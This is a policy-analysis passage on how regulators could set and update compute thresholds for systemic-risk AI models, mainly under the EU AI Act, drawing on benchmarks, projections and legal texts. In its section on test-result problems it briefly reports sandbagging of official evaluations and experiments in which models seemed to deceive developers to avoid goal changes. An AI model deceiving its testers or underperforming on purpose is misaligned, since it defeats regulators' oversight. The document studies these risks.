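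Erben and colleagues accept that capabilities spread in this way, but argue that regulators should lower the threshold only if other tools prove insufficient. Under the AI Act, the obvious tool is the Commission's power to designate an individual model below the threshold. That can work for a prominent model from a well-known company. It is less suited to a model from an obscure developer, because the Commission has to learn about the model and build a case, whereas a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold has to notify the Commission.

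Widely used models raise a different problem. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* examines risks that arise when very many people use a model, such as those from its biases. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, Paul Röttger, Dirk Hovy and their co-authors propose that large-scale use alone can make even a model that is not advanced potentially harmful. This is a good reason to look beyond the frontier, but lowering a compute threshold would be a poor response, because training compute does not show how many people will use a model. Röttger and colleagues therefore want to count users directly.

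Whether a threshold should rise with the frontier depends on what the law does to models that cross it. The AI Act mostly requires testing, reporting and precautions, so a regulator can learn from the newest models and use designation for older ones that remain dangerous. A frontier-relative threshold is defensible there if the Commission actually looks for models to designate. By contrast, a treaty that prohibited training above a compute threshold would aim to prevent anyone from building a model with certain abilities, and a threshold that rose every year would eventually permit such a model.

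### How many models each number covers

Epoch AI's list of models that it believes took at least 10^25 operations to train has 33 entries up to mid-2025. Another 22 models are probably below that threshold but could exceed it. Epoch AI found the models by reviewing recent releases from companies with enough chips, checking benchmark rankings, and searching the most-downloaded large models on the sharing site Hugging Face. It leaves out separate versions built on the same original model.

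Both numbers are approximate because developers disclose little. Where Epoch AI had no details of the training run, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and a dozen of the 33 models have estimates within that factor of the threshold. Epoch AI gives no figure for eight others, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but infers from their performance and their developers' resources that their training compute is above 10^25 FLOP.

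Erben and colleagues would raise the AI Act's threshold to 10^26, because they think 10^25 captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Only two models on the mid-2025 list have estimates that high: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Even if all eight models without estimates also exceeded 10^26, the threshold would have covered only ten models at the time of the recommendation, the bottom of the 10 to 20 range they were aiming for.

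A threshold of 10^26 would not have stayed too strict for long. Epoch AI's median projection in May 2025 was about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The threshold would therefore have suited the target for roughly one year.

Epoch AI's projection first estimates the compute of each year's largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and training time. It then estimates how many models exceed a given threshold, using the number of notable models, the number near the largest run and the historical spread of training compute. In the median scenario, investment keeps growing until the largest cluster of chips costs $200 billion in 2030. In a conservative scenario, disappointing progress limits the cost of that cluster to $30 billion, and 61 models exceed 10^26 by 2030. In an aggressive scenario, the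 cluster costs $1 trillion and 528 models exceed that threshold.

These projections probably underestimate how many models a regulator would face. They cover only publicly known, notable models, and they count several models trained from one base as one. As a threshold falls further behind the frontier, more models exceed it without meeting Epoch AI's standard of notability. For 10^23, the true total in 2025 could easily have been four times the projection. The earlier forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 falls between Epoch AI's median figures for 2027 and 2030, but this is weak confirmation because the forecast also relies mainly on Epoch AI's database.

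The number of models close to the largest run grows far more slowly than the number above a fixed threshold. In Epoch AI's median scenario, 11 notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, compared with a total of 235 above 10^26. The 11 becomes 3 in the conservative scenario and 56 in the aggressive one. A threshold that moved with the largest run would give a regulator a fairly steady workload unless AI development spread to many more companies.

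### The Joint Research Centre study's framework

Erben and colleagues give a procedure for applying the frontier-relative target. The regulator first studies the leading companies and decides how many of the most compute-intensive models it wants to cover in each assessment period. It then checks that it has, or can get, the staff to assess them. Finally, it projects how far training runs will grow before the next review and sets the threshold to allow for that growth. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so a regulator using six-month periods would plan for it to roughly double in each one.

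After that, the regulator can correct the threshold as it learns more. Erben and colleagues would raise it if evaluations of the covered models consistently find minimal risk, which they take as a sign that it is too low. If evaluations find significant risks, the regulator should document them thoroughly, including by monitoring models after release. It should also consider the effect on the market before making any change. The study recommends publishing non-binding projections of future thresholds so that developers can plan their training runs.

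This feedback is biased, however, because the regulator mainly evaluates models above the threshold. It sees plenty of evidence that some of these models are harmless, but little evidence about dangerous models below it. Over several reviews, the procedure could raise the threshold even when it should be lowered. A regulator could correct for this by testing some models below the threshold at every review and giving those results equal weight.

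The framework also assumes that training compute is growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, which may no longer be true. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements are very uncertain. The assumption held under the older estimate they cite, in which efficiency grows about threefold a year, but at the sixfold or tenfold rates in later research, efficiency is growing faster than compute. They write that their approach could fail in this case, because regulators might have to lower the threshold to keep finding the most capable models.

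A less pressing danger, according to the study, is that developers reuse old base models and improve them with later training that uses little compute, so capabilities could advance substantially while total compute barely increases. A much lower threshold would overwhelm the office with notifications and still not reliably identify the most capable models, and Erben and colleagues conclude that this scenario would invalidate compute-based governance entirely. They saw no sign of it in 2025, when training compute was still rising steeply. A regulator could watch for it by comparing successive releases from the same company. If several in a row are much more capable but the reported compute barely changes, revising the threshold will not help.

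### Rules for moving the number

A target doesn't determine who moves the threshold, when, or by how much. The simplest arrangement is to let a body change the number whenever it judges a change necessary. The AI Act leaves the timing to the Commission in this way. A body with this discretion can consider any evidence, including evidence that no formula anticipated, but nothing forces it to act. Waiting for better data is reasonable in any given month, so a regulator can keep waiting for years. If it does, it keeps receiving notifications for models well behind the frontier, while better models stay below the threshold and go unreported.

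The permanent expert office that Erben and colleagues favour would also rely on discretion, though with better information. Its particular weakness is that a company might disclose a capability it did not intend to release, just to move the threshold against its competitors.

Scheduled reviews prevent delay by forcing a decision. The summary of the study recommends two a year, each considering how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and what is known about algorithmic efficiency. Longer gaps between reviews make the threshold less accurate. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and the regulator sets the threshold to be right halfway between reviews, it will be off by a factor of at most about 1.5 with reviews every six months, 2.2 with annual reviews and 11 with reviews every three years.

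Fixed dates also help developers plan, but developers can exploit them. A company that expects the threshold to rise in July can delay a training run until then or withhold information that might change the outcome. A cluster of runs that start just after each review, or finish just below the threshold, would suggest that companies are doing this. Reviews can also become a formality. If several in a row end without a change while the covered models get older, updating the threshold has become discretionary again.

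A formula would remove the need to decide each revision. The law could multiply the threshold by five every year, or divide it by an agreed rate of efficiency growth. Developers would then know the threshold years ahead, and nobody could lobby over each revision. But the rate would come from past data and might not last. The fivefold formula gives 1.25 × 10^27 for December 2026. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, so the formula's threshold would cover no model whose training compute is publicly known. Developers may well have done larger runs without publishing the figures, or growth may have slowed. The threshold would keep rising either way. A regulator would notice the failure when the number of covered models fell towards zero, or when it rose far above the intended level because runs were growing faster than the formula allowed.

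Setting the threshold at a margin below the largest known run avoids having to predict growth. Erben and colleagues give the example of one order of magnitude, which in mid-2025 would have meant a tenth of Grok-3's total, or 4.6 × 10^25. Six models on Epoch AI's list have estimates above that, and up to eight more might exceed it, so the rule would have covered between 6 and 14 models. That is closer to the study's target of 10 to 20 models than the number covered by its recommended threshold of 10^26.

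The weakness of this rule is that one company's training run can move everyone's threshold. Before Grok-3 appeared in February 2025, the largest run with an estimate on the list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25. The threshold would have been 5 × 10^24, and Grok-3 would have raised it ninefold. Other companies' models between the old and new thresholds would have escaped the duties even though their capabilities hadn't changed. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend among leading models instead, which would smooth out such jumps. A ranking is another option. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute at its release. That works in a database, but a developer planning a run would have to know its rivals' secret plans to tell whether the law would cover it.

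A margin rule also depends on honest disclosure of the largest run. A leading company that kept its run secret would keep the threshold low and leave smaller rivals with more duties. Where the law requires notification, the regulator has better figures than the public, though it may be unable to publish them. The rule does not respond to better algorithms either. A regulator could detect this problem by searching benchmark rankings, much as Epoch AI does, for models below the threshold that have started to appear near the top.

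### A line tied to open-weight models

The United States briefly adopted a rule that linked one of its thresholds to the best open-weight model. The AI Diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025, restricted exports of advanced chips and of model weights, the learned parameters needed to run a model. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the controls on weights would "initially" apply to closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. A machine-generated summary in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws, describes the threshold as adjustable.

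Published open-weight models were exempt, and so were most models that developers built from them. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's account of the rule, a derived model was controlled if its additional training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. Since 2.5 × 10^25 is a quarter of 10^26, the percentage would matter only once the most advanced open-weight model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model on Epoch AI's list, took 3.8 × 10^25, so the fixed number applied at first.

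The idea makes sense for export controls, because stopping a company from exporting a model achieves little if foreign buyers can download an equally good one. A regulator could extend it to a main threshold, covering only models trained with more compute than the best open-weight model. But the best open-weight model is not always the one trained with the most compute. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is newer and stronger than Llama 3.1 405B, yet took an estimated tenth of the compute. A threshold that followed the best open-weight model would have fallen tenfold, and controls would then have covered closed models weaker than the one anyone could download. The Diffusion rule's fixed minimum prevents such a fall, but only because the threshold stops following open-weight models when their training compute is below that minimum.

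The logic is even weaker for safety rules. A company that openly released a powerful model would free the developers of every comparable closed model from their duties, even if the release had made the world more dangerous. The regulator would see the number of covered models drop suddenly after a single release.

The United States never tested the idea. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced the rule's withdrawal. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that, at the time, the bureau still had to publish a formal notice and intended to write a replacement, but had not said when it would come or what it would contain. AGORA now lists the rule as defunct.

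### Combining the rules

These arrangements can offset one another's weaknesses. Erben and colleagues mention emergency adjustments for sudden breakthroughs and a minimum period between changes for stability. A regulator that wants the threshold to track the frontier could also set a provisional number before each six-monthly review, at some margin below the trend in the largest training runs. That number would take effect unless the reviewers published reasons for choosing another, so the threshold would move even if they did nothing. They could choose a lower number if tests found dangerous models below the threshold.

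## Turning experts' capability assessments into a number

Experts who review a compute threshold mostly work from test results, but the threshold is written in law as a number of operations. To convert test results into that number, they have to decide how well a model must perform to warrant extra duties, then estimate how much training compute a developer currently needs to reach that level.

The most detailed proposal for the first step is Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren's *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), one of six outside studies that the Joint Research Centre published together. They wanted to identify models with high-impact capabilities directly from test scores, so they didn't take the second step. A regulator could take that step with a simple equation, though some of its inputs are very uncertain.

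### Choosing the benchmarks

Under the study's criteria, a benchmark should be generally accepted by researchers and should measure general ability or a skill that the other tests miss. It should not be saturated, which the study defines as the three best models scoring within one percentage point of the maximum. Running it should not cost much more than $1,000 or take a skilled person more than three days.

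Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has ten-option questions on many subjects, GPQA Diamond has science questions that can take an expert over half an hour, MATH Level 5 is the hardest part of a mathematics test, and HumanEval tests programming. The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test models as agents, which use tools to work through a software or machine-learning task in many steps. These two are expensive to run, so the researchers would use only part of each, such as 50 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Their trial run covered 33 models but used only the first four benchmarks, so it didn't test any model as an agent.

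### Reducing four scores to one

Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the results using principal component analysis. Each model has four scores, so it can be plotted as a point on four axes. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the points form a long, narrow cloud. The analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, called the first principal component, and a model's position along that direction is its capability score.

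The regulator first subtracts each benchmark's average from the results and divides by their spread, so that a benchmark with widely varying results doesn't dominate. It then chooses the weights that make the weighted sum vary most across models. For the 33 models, the weights are 3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH Level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. Anyone can then score a model by hand, including a new one, by multiplying each of its four results, as a fraction between 0 and 1, by the benchmark's weight, adding the products and subtracting 5.25, which gives an average model a score of zero.

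This single score accounts for only 69% of the variation in the test results. The analysis also gives most weight to whatever separates the models in the table, which may not be what makes a model dangerous. Once the scores are adjusted for spread, the four benchmarks have nearly equal weights, from 23% to 26%, so a plain average would rank the models in much the same way. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer averaging as a simpler alternative, optionally with weights based on expert consensus. The simpler version seems better for a legal test, because the weights from a principal component analysis change whenever the regulator adds models to the table.

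### Setting the cut-off

The regulator then picks a reference model that it considers borderline, and that model's score becomes the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration, and its score set the cut-off at 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reached it. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
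| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o (cut-off) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.3% | 39.3% | 73.3% | 15.2% | −1.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

The capability score and the AI Act's compute threshold give different results for two of these models. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well above the threshold, but its score is below the cut-off. DeepSeek-V3's score is almost twice the cut-off, but it is below the compute threshold, because even its later version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations in total.

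Some of the data are plainly wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked near the bottom because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, appears to beat OpenAI's o1-preview on the hardest mathematics questions, which isn't believable. The study filled a few gaps in its data with estimates, and this result may be one of them. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and say a real one would need much more rigour.

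DeepSeek-R1's failure also shows a risk in the study's cheaper way of testing. A provider would first run only MMLU-Pro, and a model scoring below 65% would need no further tests. The provider would test the remaining models on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, and run the expensive agent tests only on those that did well enough. On the study's data, the first step would exempt 19 of the 33 models, including DeepSeek-R1. A regulator could avoid such mistakes by checking why a model failed before exempting it.

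Hobbhahn and colleagues also tested how stable the ranking was. When they added random errors of about 5 percentage points to the results, the order changed for only 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models. Removing any one benchmark had a similar effect. But even when the overall ranking is stable, small errors can move the few models near a legal cut-off from one side to the other. Mistral Large missed the cut-off by 0.05 and would have reached it with about two more percentage points on MMLU-Pro.

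Errors of that size are common. Epoch AI reports that its benchmark results can differ from other testers' for the same model, probably because testers use different settings, which they often don't publish. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) warns that leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise. A regulator should therefore test borderline models several times and publish a margin of error with the cut-off.

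The study recommends updating the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months. Its cut-off would rise as the best models improve. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues already considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. A regulator that wanted a threshold that stays at a fixed level of capability would keep the same reference model and change only the tests.

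### Converting the score into compute

Suppose that a model's score rises steadily with the logarithm of its training compute and, as methods improve, with time:

S = a + b log10(C) + ct

Here S is the score, C is training compute and t is the number of years since the regulator fitted the equation. The constant a sets the starting level, b is how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds, and c is how many points better methods add each year. If the experts choose a cut-off S*, the compute threshold T is the amount of compute that gives exactly that score:

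log10(T) = (S* − a − ct) / b

In this invented example, a is −190, b is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and c is 5 points a year. With a cut-off of 60 points, the formula becomes log10(T) = 25 − 0.5t. The threshold starts at 10^25 operations and falls by a factor of about 3.2 each year, to 3.2 × 10^24 after one year and 10^24 after two.

The same formula works for a frontier-relative threshold, but the cut-off also has to rise. In this example, raising it by 5 points a year would keep the compute threshold at 10^25. For the threshold to keep up with training runs that grow fivefold a year, the experts would have to raise the cut-off by about 12 points a year.

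Real models don't fall exactly on the line, because some developers get more out of their compute than others. If scores typically differ from the line by 5 points, the threshold is uncertain by a factor of about 3.2 either way. After one year, training a typical model at the cut-off could have taken anywhere from 10^24 to 10^25 operations. The 5-point figure is probably optimistic. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found 61-fold differences in compute between models of equal capability, which would correspond to about 18 points on this scale.

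Data on real models suggest that b is a bigger problem than the scatter. Ho and colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to estimate algorithmic progress, and on their scale GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 scores 2.28. Moving the cut-off from GPT-4o to o1 would multiply the compute threshold by about 21 if compute adds as much capability as it did on average in the three Llama families. The factor is 13 using the Llama 2 figures alone and 70 using the Llama 3.1 figures alone, so experts who agree on the reference model could still propose thresholds that differ more than fivefold.

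Using o1 creates another problem, because OpenAI improved it largely by training it to reason at length before answering. The equation treats this improvement as if it came from more training compute, so it could produce a threshold above o1's own training compute.

The value of c depends on which models the regulator follows. Ho and colleagues estimated sixfold annual progress by following the most capable models at each point in time. When they instead followed the models with the best methods, whatever their size, they got ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. The higher figure is more relevant to a fixed-capability threshold, because the most efficient developers are the first to reach the capability cut-off with less compute than the threshold.

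### Who pays for mistakes

A false positive is a model that crosses the compute threshold but falls short of the capability cut-off. Its provider pays for evaluations, security and paperwork that the law wasn't meant to require. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado calls this a compliance tax and adds that covering too many models weakens the focus of a law meant for exceptional ones. Regulators also lose staff time. The cost is heaviest for small firms because a fixed amount of paperwork takes up a larger share of their budgets.

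False negatives, which are capable models below the threshold, harm the public more than false positives do. But experts are likely to hear many more complaints about false positives, because a provider saves money when the regulator overlooks its model, and the people the model might harm probably don't know it was overlooked.

The experts can allow for this imbalance when they set the number. Suppose missing a capable model is r times as bad as covering a harmless one. The regulator should then cover every model whose chance of reaching the cut-off is greater than 1/(1 + r). In the invented example, assume scores follow a bell curve around the line with a standard deviation of 5 points. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold after one year is 3.2 × 10^24. If a miss is five times as bad, the regulator should cover models with more than a one-in-six chance, which lowers the threshold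 to about 10^24. If a miss is twenty times as bad, the threshold falls to about 5 × 10^23.

The value of r depends on how much risk a society will accept, so no benchmark can determine it. The Commission or the legislature should choose it openly and leave the rest to the experts. Under the AI Act, r should probably be well above 1, because false negatives are much harder to discover than false positives.

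### Problems with the test results

The study's four benchmarks leave little room to measure further improvement. A model with perfect results on all of them would score 4.90. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 3.11, so a perfect model would be only 1.8 points ahead of it, less than o3-mini's lead over GPT-4o. In 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that HumanEval might already be saturated and that MMLU-Pro might soon be. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had introduced SWE-bench Verified, said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

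Saturation also makes the conversion to compute less accurate. Near the top of a test, a tenfold increase in compute adds fewer points, so the same scoring error causes a larger error in the threshold. If b fell from 10 to 5 points in the invented example, a 5-point error would change the threshold by a factor of 10 instead of 3.2.

Another problem is that public test questions end up in training data, and a model may then reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on the questions, so leakage makes progress look faster than it is and pushes the compute threshold down too quickly. Hobbhahn and colleagues want public questions so that providers can test their own models, but also suggest that the regulator keep some test sets hidden. The regulator should probably use the hidden questions to decide borderline cases, although providers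 then couldn't be sure of the result in advance.

A provider might also want a low score. It could train a model to do badly on the official tests, or put little effort into getting good answers. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputational damage to discourage this, since customers see a low score as a sign of a poor model. But a provider could advertise its best result and send the regulator a worse one obtained with different settings. The study has a better safeguard, under which the regulator's score counts if it is substantially higher than the provider's and was obtained with the method the provider claims to have used.

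The model itself may deceive its testers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) mentions early experiments in which advanced models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, though researchers dispute how well this predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. Even without deception, low scores are weaker evidence than high ones. A high score on unseen questions shows that a model can do the task, but a low score may only reflect a poor testing method, as happened with DeepSeek-R1.

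To estimate b and c, the experts also need to know the training compute of the models they test. According to a reply in the discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. The AI Office can ask providers for these figures, but the notifications it receives are mostly about models above the threshold. If it fitted the equation only to those models, it would leave out the efficient smaller ones that matter most for a fixed-capability threshold. It should therefore also collect figures from some developers of models below the threshold.

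### Capability indices

Epoch AI has a partial remedy for saturation. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, puts 41 benchmarks on a single scale, using the method of Ho and colleagues. In full, their equation is

expected result = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, and α sets how quickly results improve as capability rises. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. When models master one benchmark, harder ones can still reveal differences between them. The score that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, by contrast, requires a result or an estimate for every model on every benchmark.

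An index number also means little to a lawmaker, but Ho and colleagues found that their index predicts fairly well the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Their formula gives about 7 minutes for GPT-4o and 3 hours for GPT-5. A legislature could therefore define the cut-off as a task length, which people outside the field can understand. If we use the average Llama figure again, each doubling of that length would raise the compute threshold about threefold.

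The ECI still reduces a model's capabilities to one number. This loses less information than one might expect, because scores in different subjects tend to rise together. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different subject categories, not far below the 0.79 within a category. However, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a second pattern, in which models are good at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics, as Anthropic's Claude models often are. An index could understate the cyber threat from such a model. Researchers also disagree about how many separate abilities the results reflect. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three with another that found only one.

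The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues think theirs lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. An index is therefore more useful for following the general trend than for deciding whether a particular model is above a legal cut-off.

### Testing for specific dangers

A general score can miss a model that is below the frontier overall but good at something dangerous. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models*, another study in the Joint Research Centre's collection, warns that such a model could help with cyberattacks or nuclear attacks, and recommends adding tests for specific harms. Every model would first take cheap tests of general ability and quick checks for manipulation and loss of human control. Models would go on to the full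 safety tests if they scored above a minimum, raised concerns, or were intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis. A group of experts from several fields would set the minimum.

Cybersecurity tests are fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. The study cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and cautions that many cover only very narrow topics. It also cites AI Luminate, a test covering 12 kinds of hazard, on which many models give unsafe answers more than 10% of the time.

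Most safety results would be hard to convert into an amount of compute. How often a model refuses dangerous requests depends largely on how its developer trained it to behave, and the developer can change that with very little compute. Tests of what a model can do when it isn't refusing, such as how well it finds software vulnerabilities, suit the equation better. Experts could work out a compute threshold for each dangerous capability and use the lowest. The remaining safety results would be more useful for deciding whether to designate individual models below the threshold.

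### Asking the experts directly

The experts still have to choose the benchmarks and the reference model, and to estimate how much compute a capability takes when the data are poor. Committee discussion is unreliable for this because the first or most senior speaker can sway the others. In a structured procedure, each expert would privately write down an estimate, a range and their reasons. A facilitator would circulate these without names, and the experts would then revise their estimates. The facilitator could also ask about models whose compute is known, to see which experts' ranges tend to contain the right answer.

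The way the regulator combines the answers can change the threshold considerably. Suppose five experts estimate the compute needed to reach the cut-off at 10^24, 2 × 10^24, 3 × 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations (again, invented figures). The median is 3 × 10^24, but the ordinary average is 2.3 × 10^25, almost eight times as high, because the highest estimate dominates it. The median is the safer choice, as long as the regulator publishes the full range and investigates why the highest estimate is so far from the others.

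Combining test results raises a similar problem. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of average for deciding which models count as general-purpose. A model that scores 0.9 in one area and 0.3 in another has an ordinary average of 0.6, but a harmonic average, which penalises weak results, of only 0.45. With a cut-off of 0.5, the choice of average would determine whether the law applies. Penalising weak areas makes little sense in a law concerned with dangerous abilities, because a model that is bad at chemistry can still be a serious cyber threat.

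Structured judgement works best for quantities that tests can't measure well, such as how much an expert attacker could improve a model's performance. It doesn't correct errors that all the experts share. If they all rely on the same published estimates of algorithmic progress, their agreement adds little evidence.

### Counting users

The Joint Research Centre's reach study, by Röttger and colleagues, sets out how a regulator could count a model's users. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Reading an article that a model wrote doesn't count, since otherwise nearly everyone online would be a user of every major model.

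Under the proposal, companies that offer a model to the public or to their own staff would report its monthly users to the regulator. They would count registered users, internet addresses where users need not register, and customers who connect their own software to the model. A person would count only after making more than a set number of requests. Because several companies may offer the same model, the regulator would add up the reports for each one. Röttger and colleagues expect that companies would have to report once they had thousands of users, which would probably include hundreds of companies. They expect reach to affect a model's classification only at millions of users. They suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold, since nobody yet knows how users are distributed.

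Annex XIII of the AI Act already requires the Commission to consider a model's reach when designating it. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

User counts could supplement a compute threshold but not replace it. A company can't know how many users a model will have until after release, when it is too late to require pre-release testing. The count would also leave out anyone who runs an open model privately, including a criminal group. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They examined a draft of the EU code of practice for models with systemic risk, which concentrates on dangers from advanced capabilities.

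### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's spending, rather than a model's training compute, to decide who has to follow the rules. Their illustrative legal text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The company's duties could then extend to how it protects trade secrets, guards against insider threats and uses AI in its own research, none of which depends on a particular model crossing a threshold.

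Experts can keep updating a compute threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it will still become a worse guide to capability. Their main evidence is OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less compute than the threshold in California's vetoed bill. They also point out that training compute is becoming harder to define. If a model above the threshold helps to discover a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold, lawmakers would have to decide whether the rules should cover the second model too.

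They argue that a spending threshold would need changing less often, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Generalist lawmakers would also find it easier to follow. But it would lose meaning over time. If each year chip performance per dollar rises 49% and algorithmic efficiency triples, the same budget buys about 4.5 times as much effective compute after one year and about 90 times as much after three.

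A spending threshold could also miss small, efficient developers. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, a final training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so a company could do several a year and still spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach might not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They worry less about companies dividing their spending among subsidiaries, because courts already know how to treat related firms as one and there are few companies to watch.

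The Institute for Law & AI prefers compute thresholds for now because they are clear, measurable and verifiable, but it would combine them with other measures. Some American laws already do this. According to Maldonado, California's SB 53 defines frontier models by compute but applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Smaller companies are exempt from those rules even if their models are dangerous.

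Ball and Ramakrishnan describe another combination as a sensible intermediate step. A company that trained even one model above a compute threshold would take on duties for all its risky activities. Experts would still have to set a threshold that covered the right companies, but it would matter less if one of a covered company's later models fell just below it.

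## Changing the EU threshold by delegated act, step by step

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations by a delegated act, a binding measure that amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law. The European Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments vote, can block the measure, but neither has to approve it. Even if the Commission moved quickly, the change would probably take seven or eight months.

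The European Commission's *Article 51*, *Article 52* and *Article 97* pages give the wording in force since 27 July 2026. Article 51 defines the class of models with systemic risk and contains the power to amend the threshold. Article 52 covers how individual models enter and leave the class, and Article 97 sets the rules for using delegated powers.

### Two routes into the class

A general-purpose model belongs to the class if it meets either condition in Article 51(1). Point (a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. Point (b) covers models that the Commission designates because their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a). The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel.

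Paragraph 2 contains the presumption about models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is only a rule of evidence for point (a). A model trained with less compute can still have high-impact capabilities, and its provider then has the same duties.

But the Commission might never hear about that model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list only two triggers for notification: the model exceeds the compute threshold, or it is a sufficiently large modification of a model that has high-impact capabilities. The Commission implies that a delegated act could add other triggers. Until one does, the compute threshold largely determines which models providers report.

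### How far the Commission has a duty to act

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". "Shall" normally creates an obligation in EU law. Under Article 52(4), by contrast, the Commission merely "is empowered" to amend the criteria for designating models, which supports reading Article 51(3) as an obligation. *Recital 111*, in the preamble, also supports this reading because it describes 10^25 as an "initial threshold" that "should be adjusted over time". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own.

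However, the obligation applies only if a condition is met, and the Commission decides whether it is. The act sets no date for a first revision and no schedule of reviews. In answers to common questions, the European Commission (2025) says that the act's list of high-risk uses must be reviewed every year, but says only that it can adapt the threshold.

Legislators can write firmer duties into law. For example, Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts on overlaps with product-safety law. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, published the text online in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

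The best reading is probably that the Commission must act once the threshold has clearly stopped reflecting the state of the art, but has wide discretion to decide when that has happened. A member state, Parliament or the Council could sue the Commission under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) for failing to act, but would first have to call on it to act and give it two months to respond.

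Sweden won a case of this kind in 2015, over the Commission's failure to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. But that law set a deadline, which the Commission had clearly missed. A claimant challenging inaction on the AI threshold would have to show that the Commission could not reasonably have judged the existing number adequate. The Commission could reply that estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary widely and that experts disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall.

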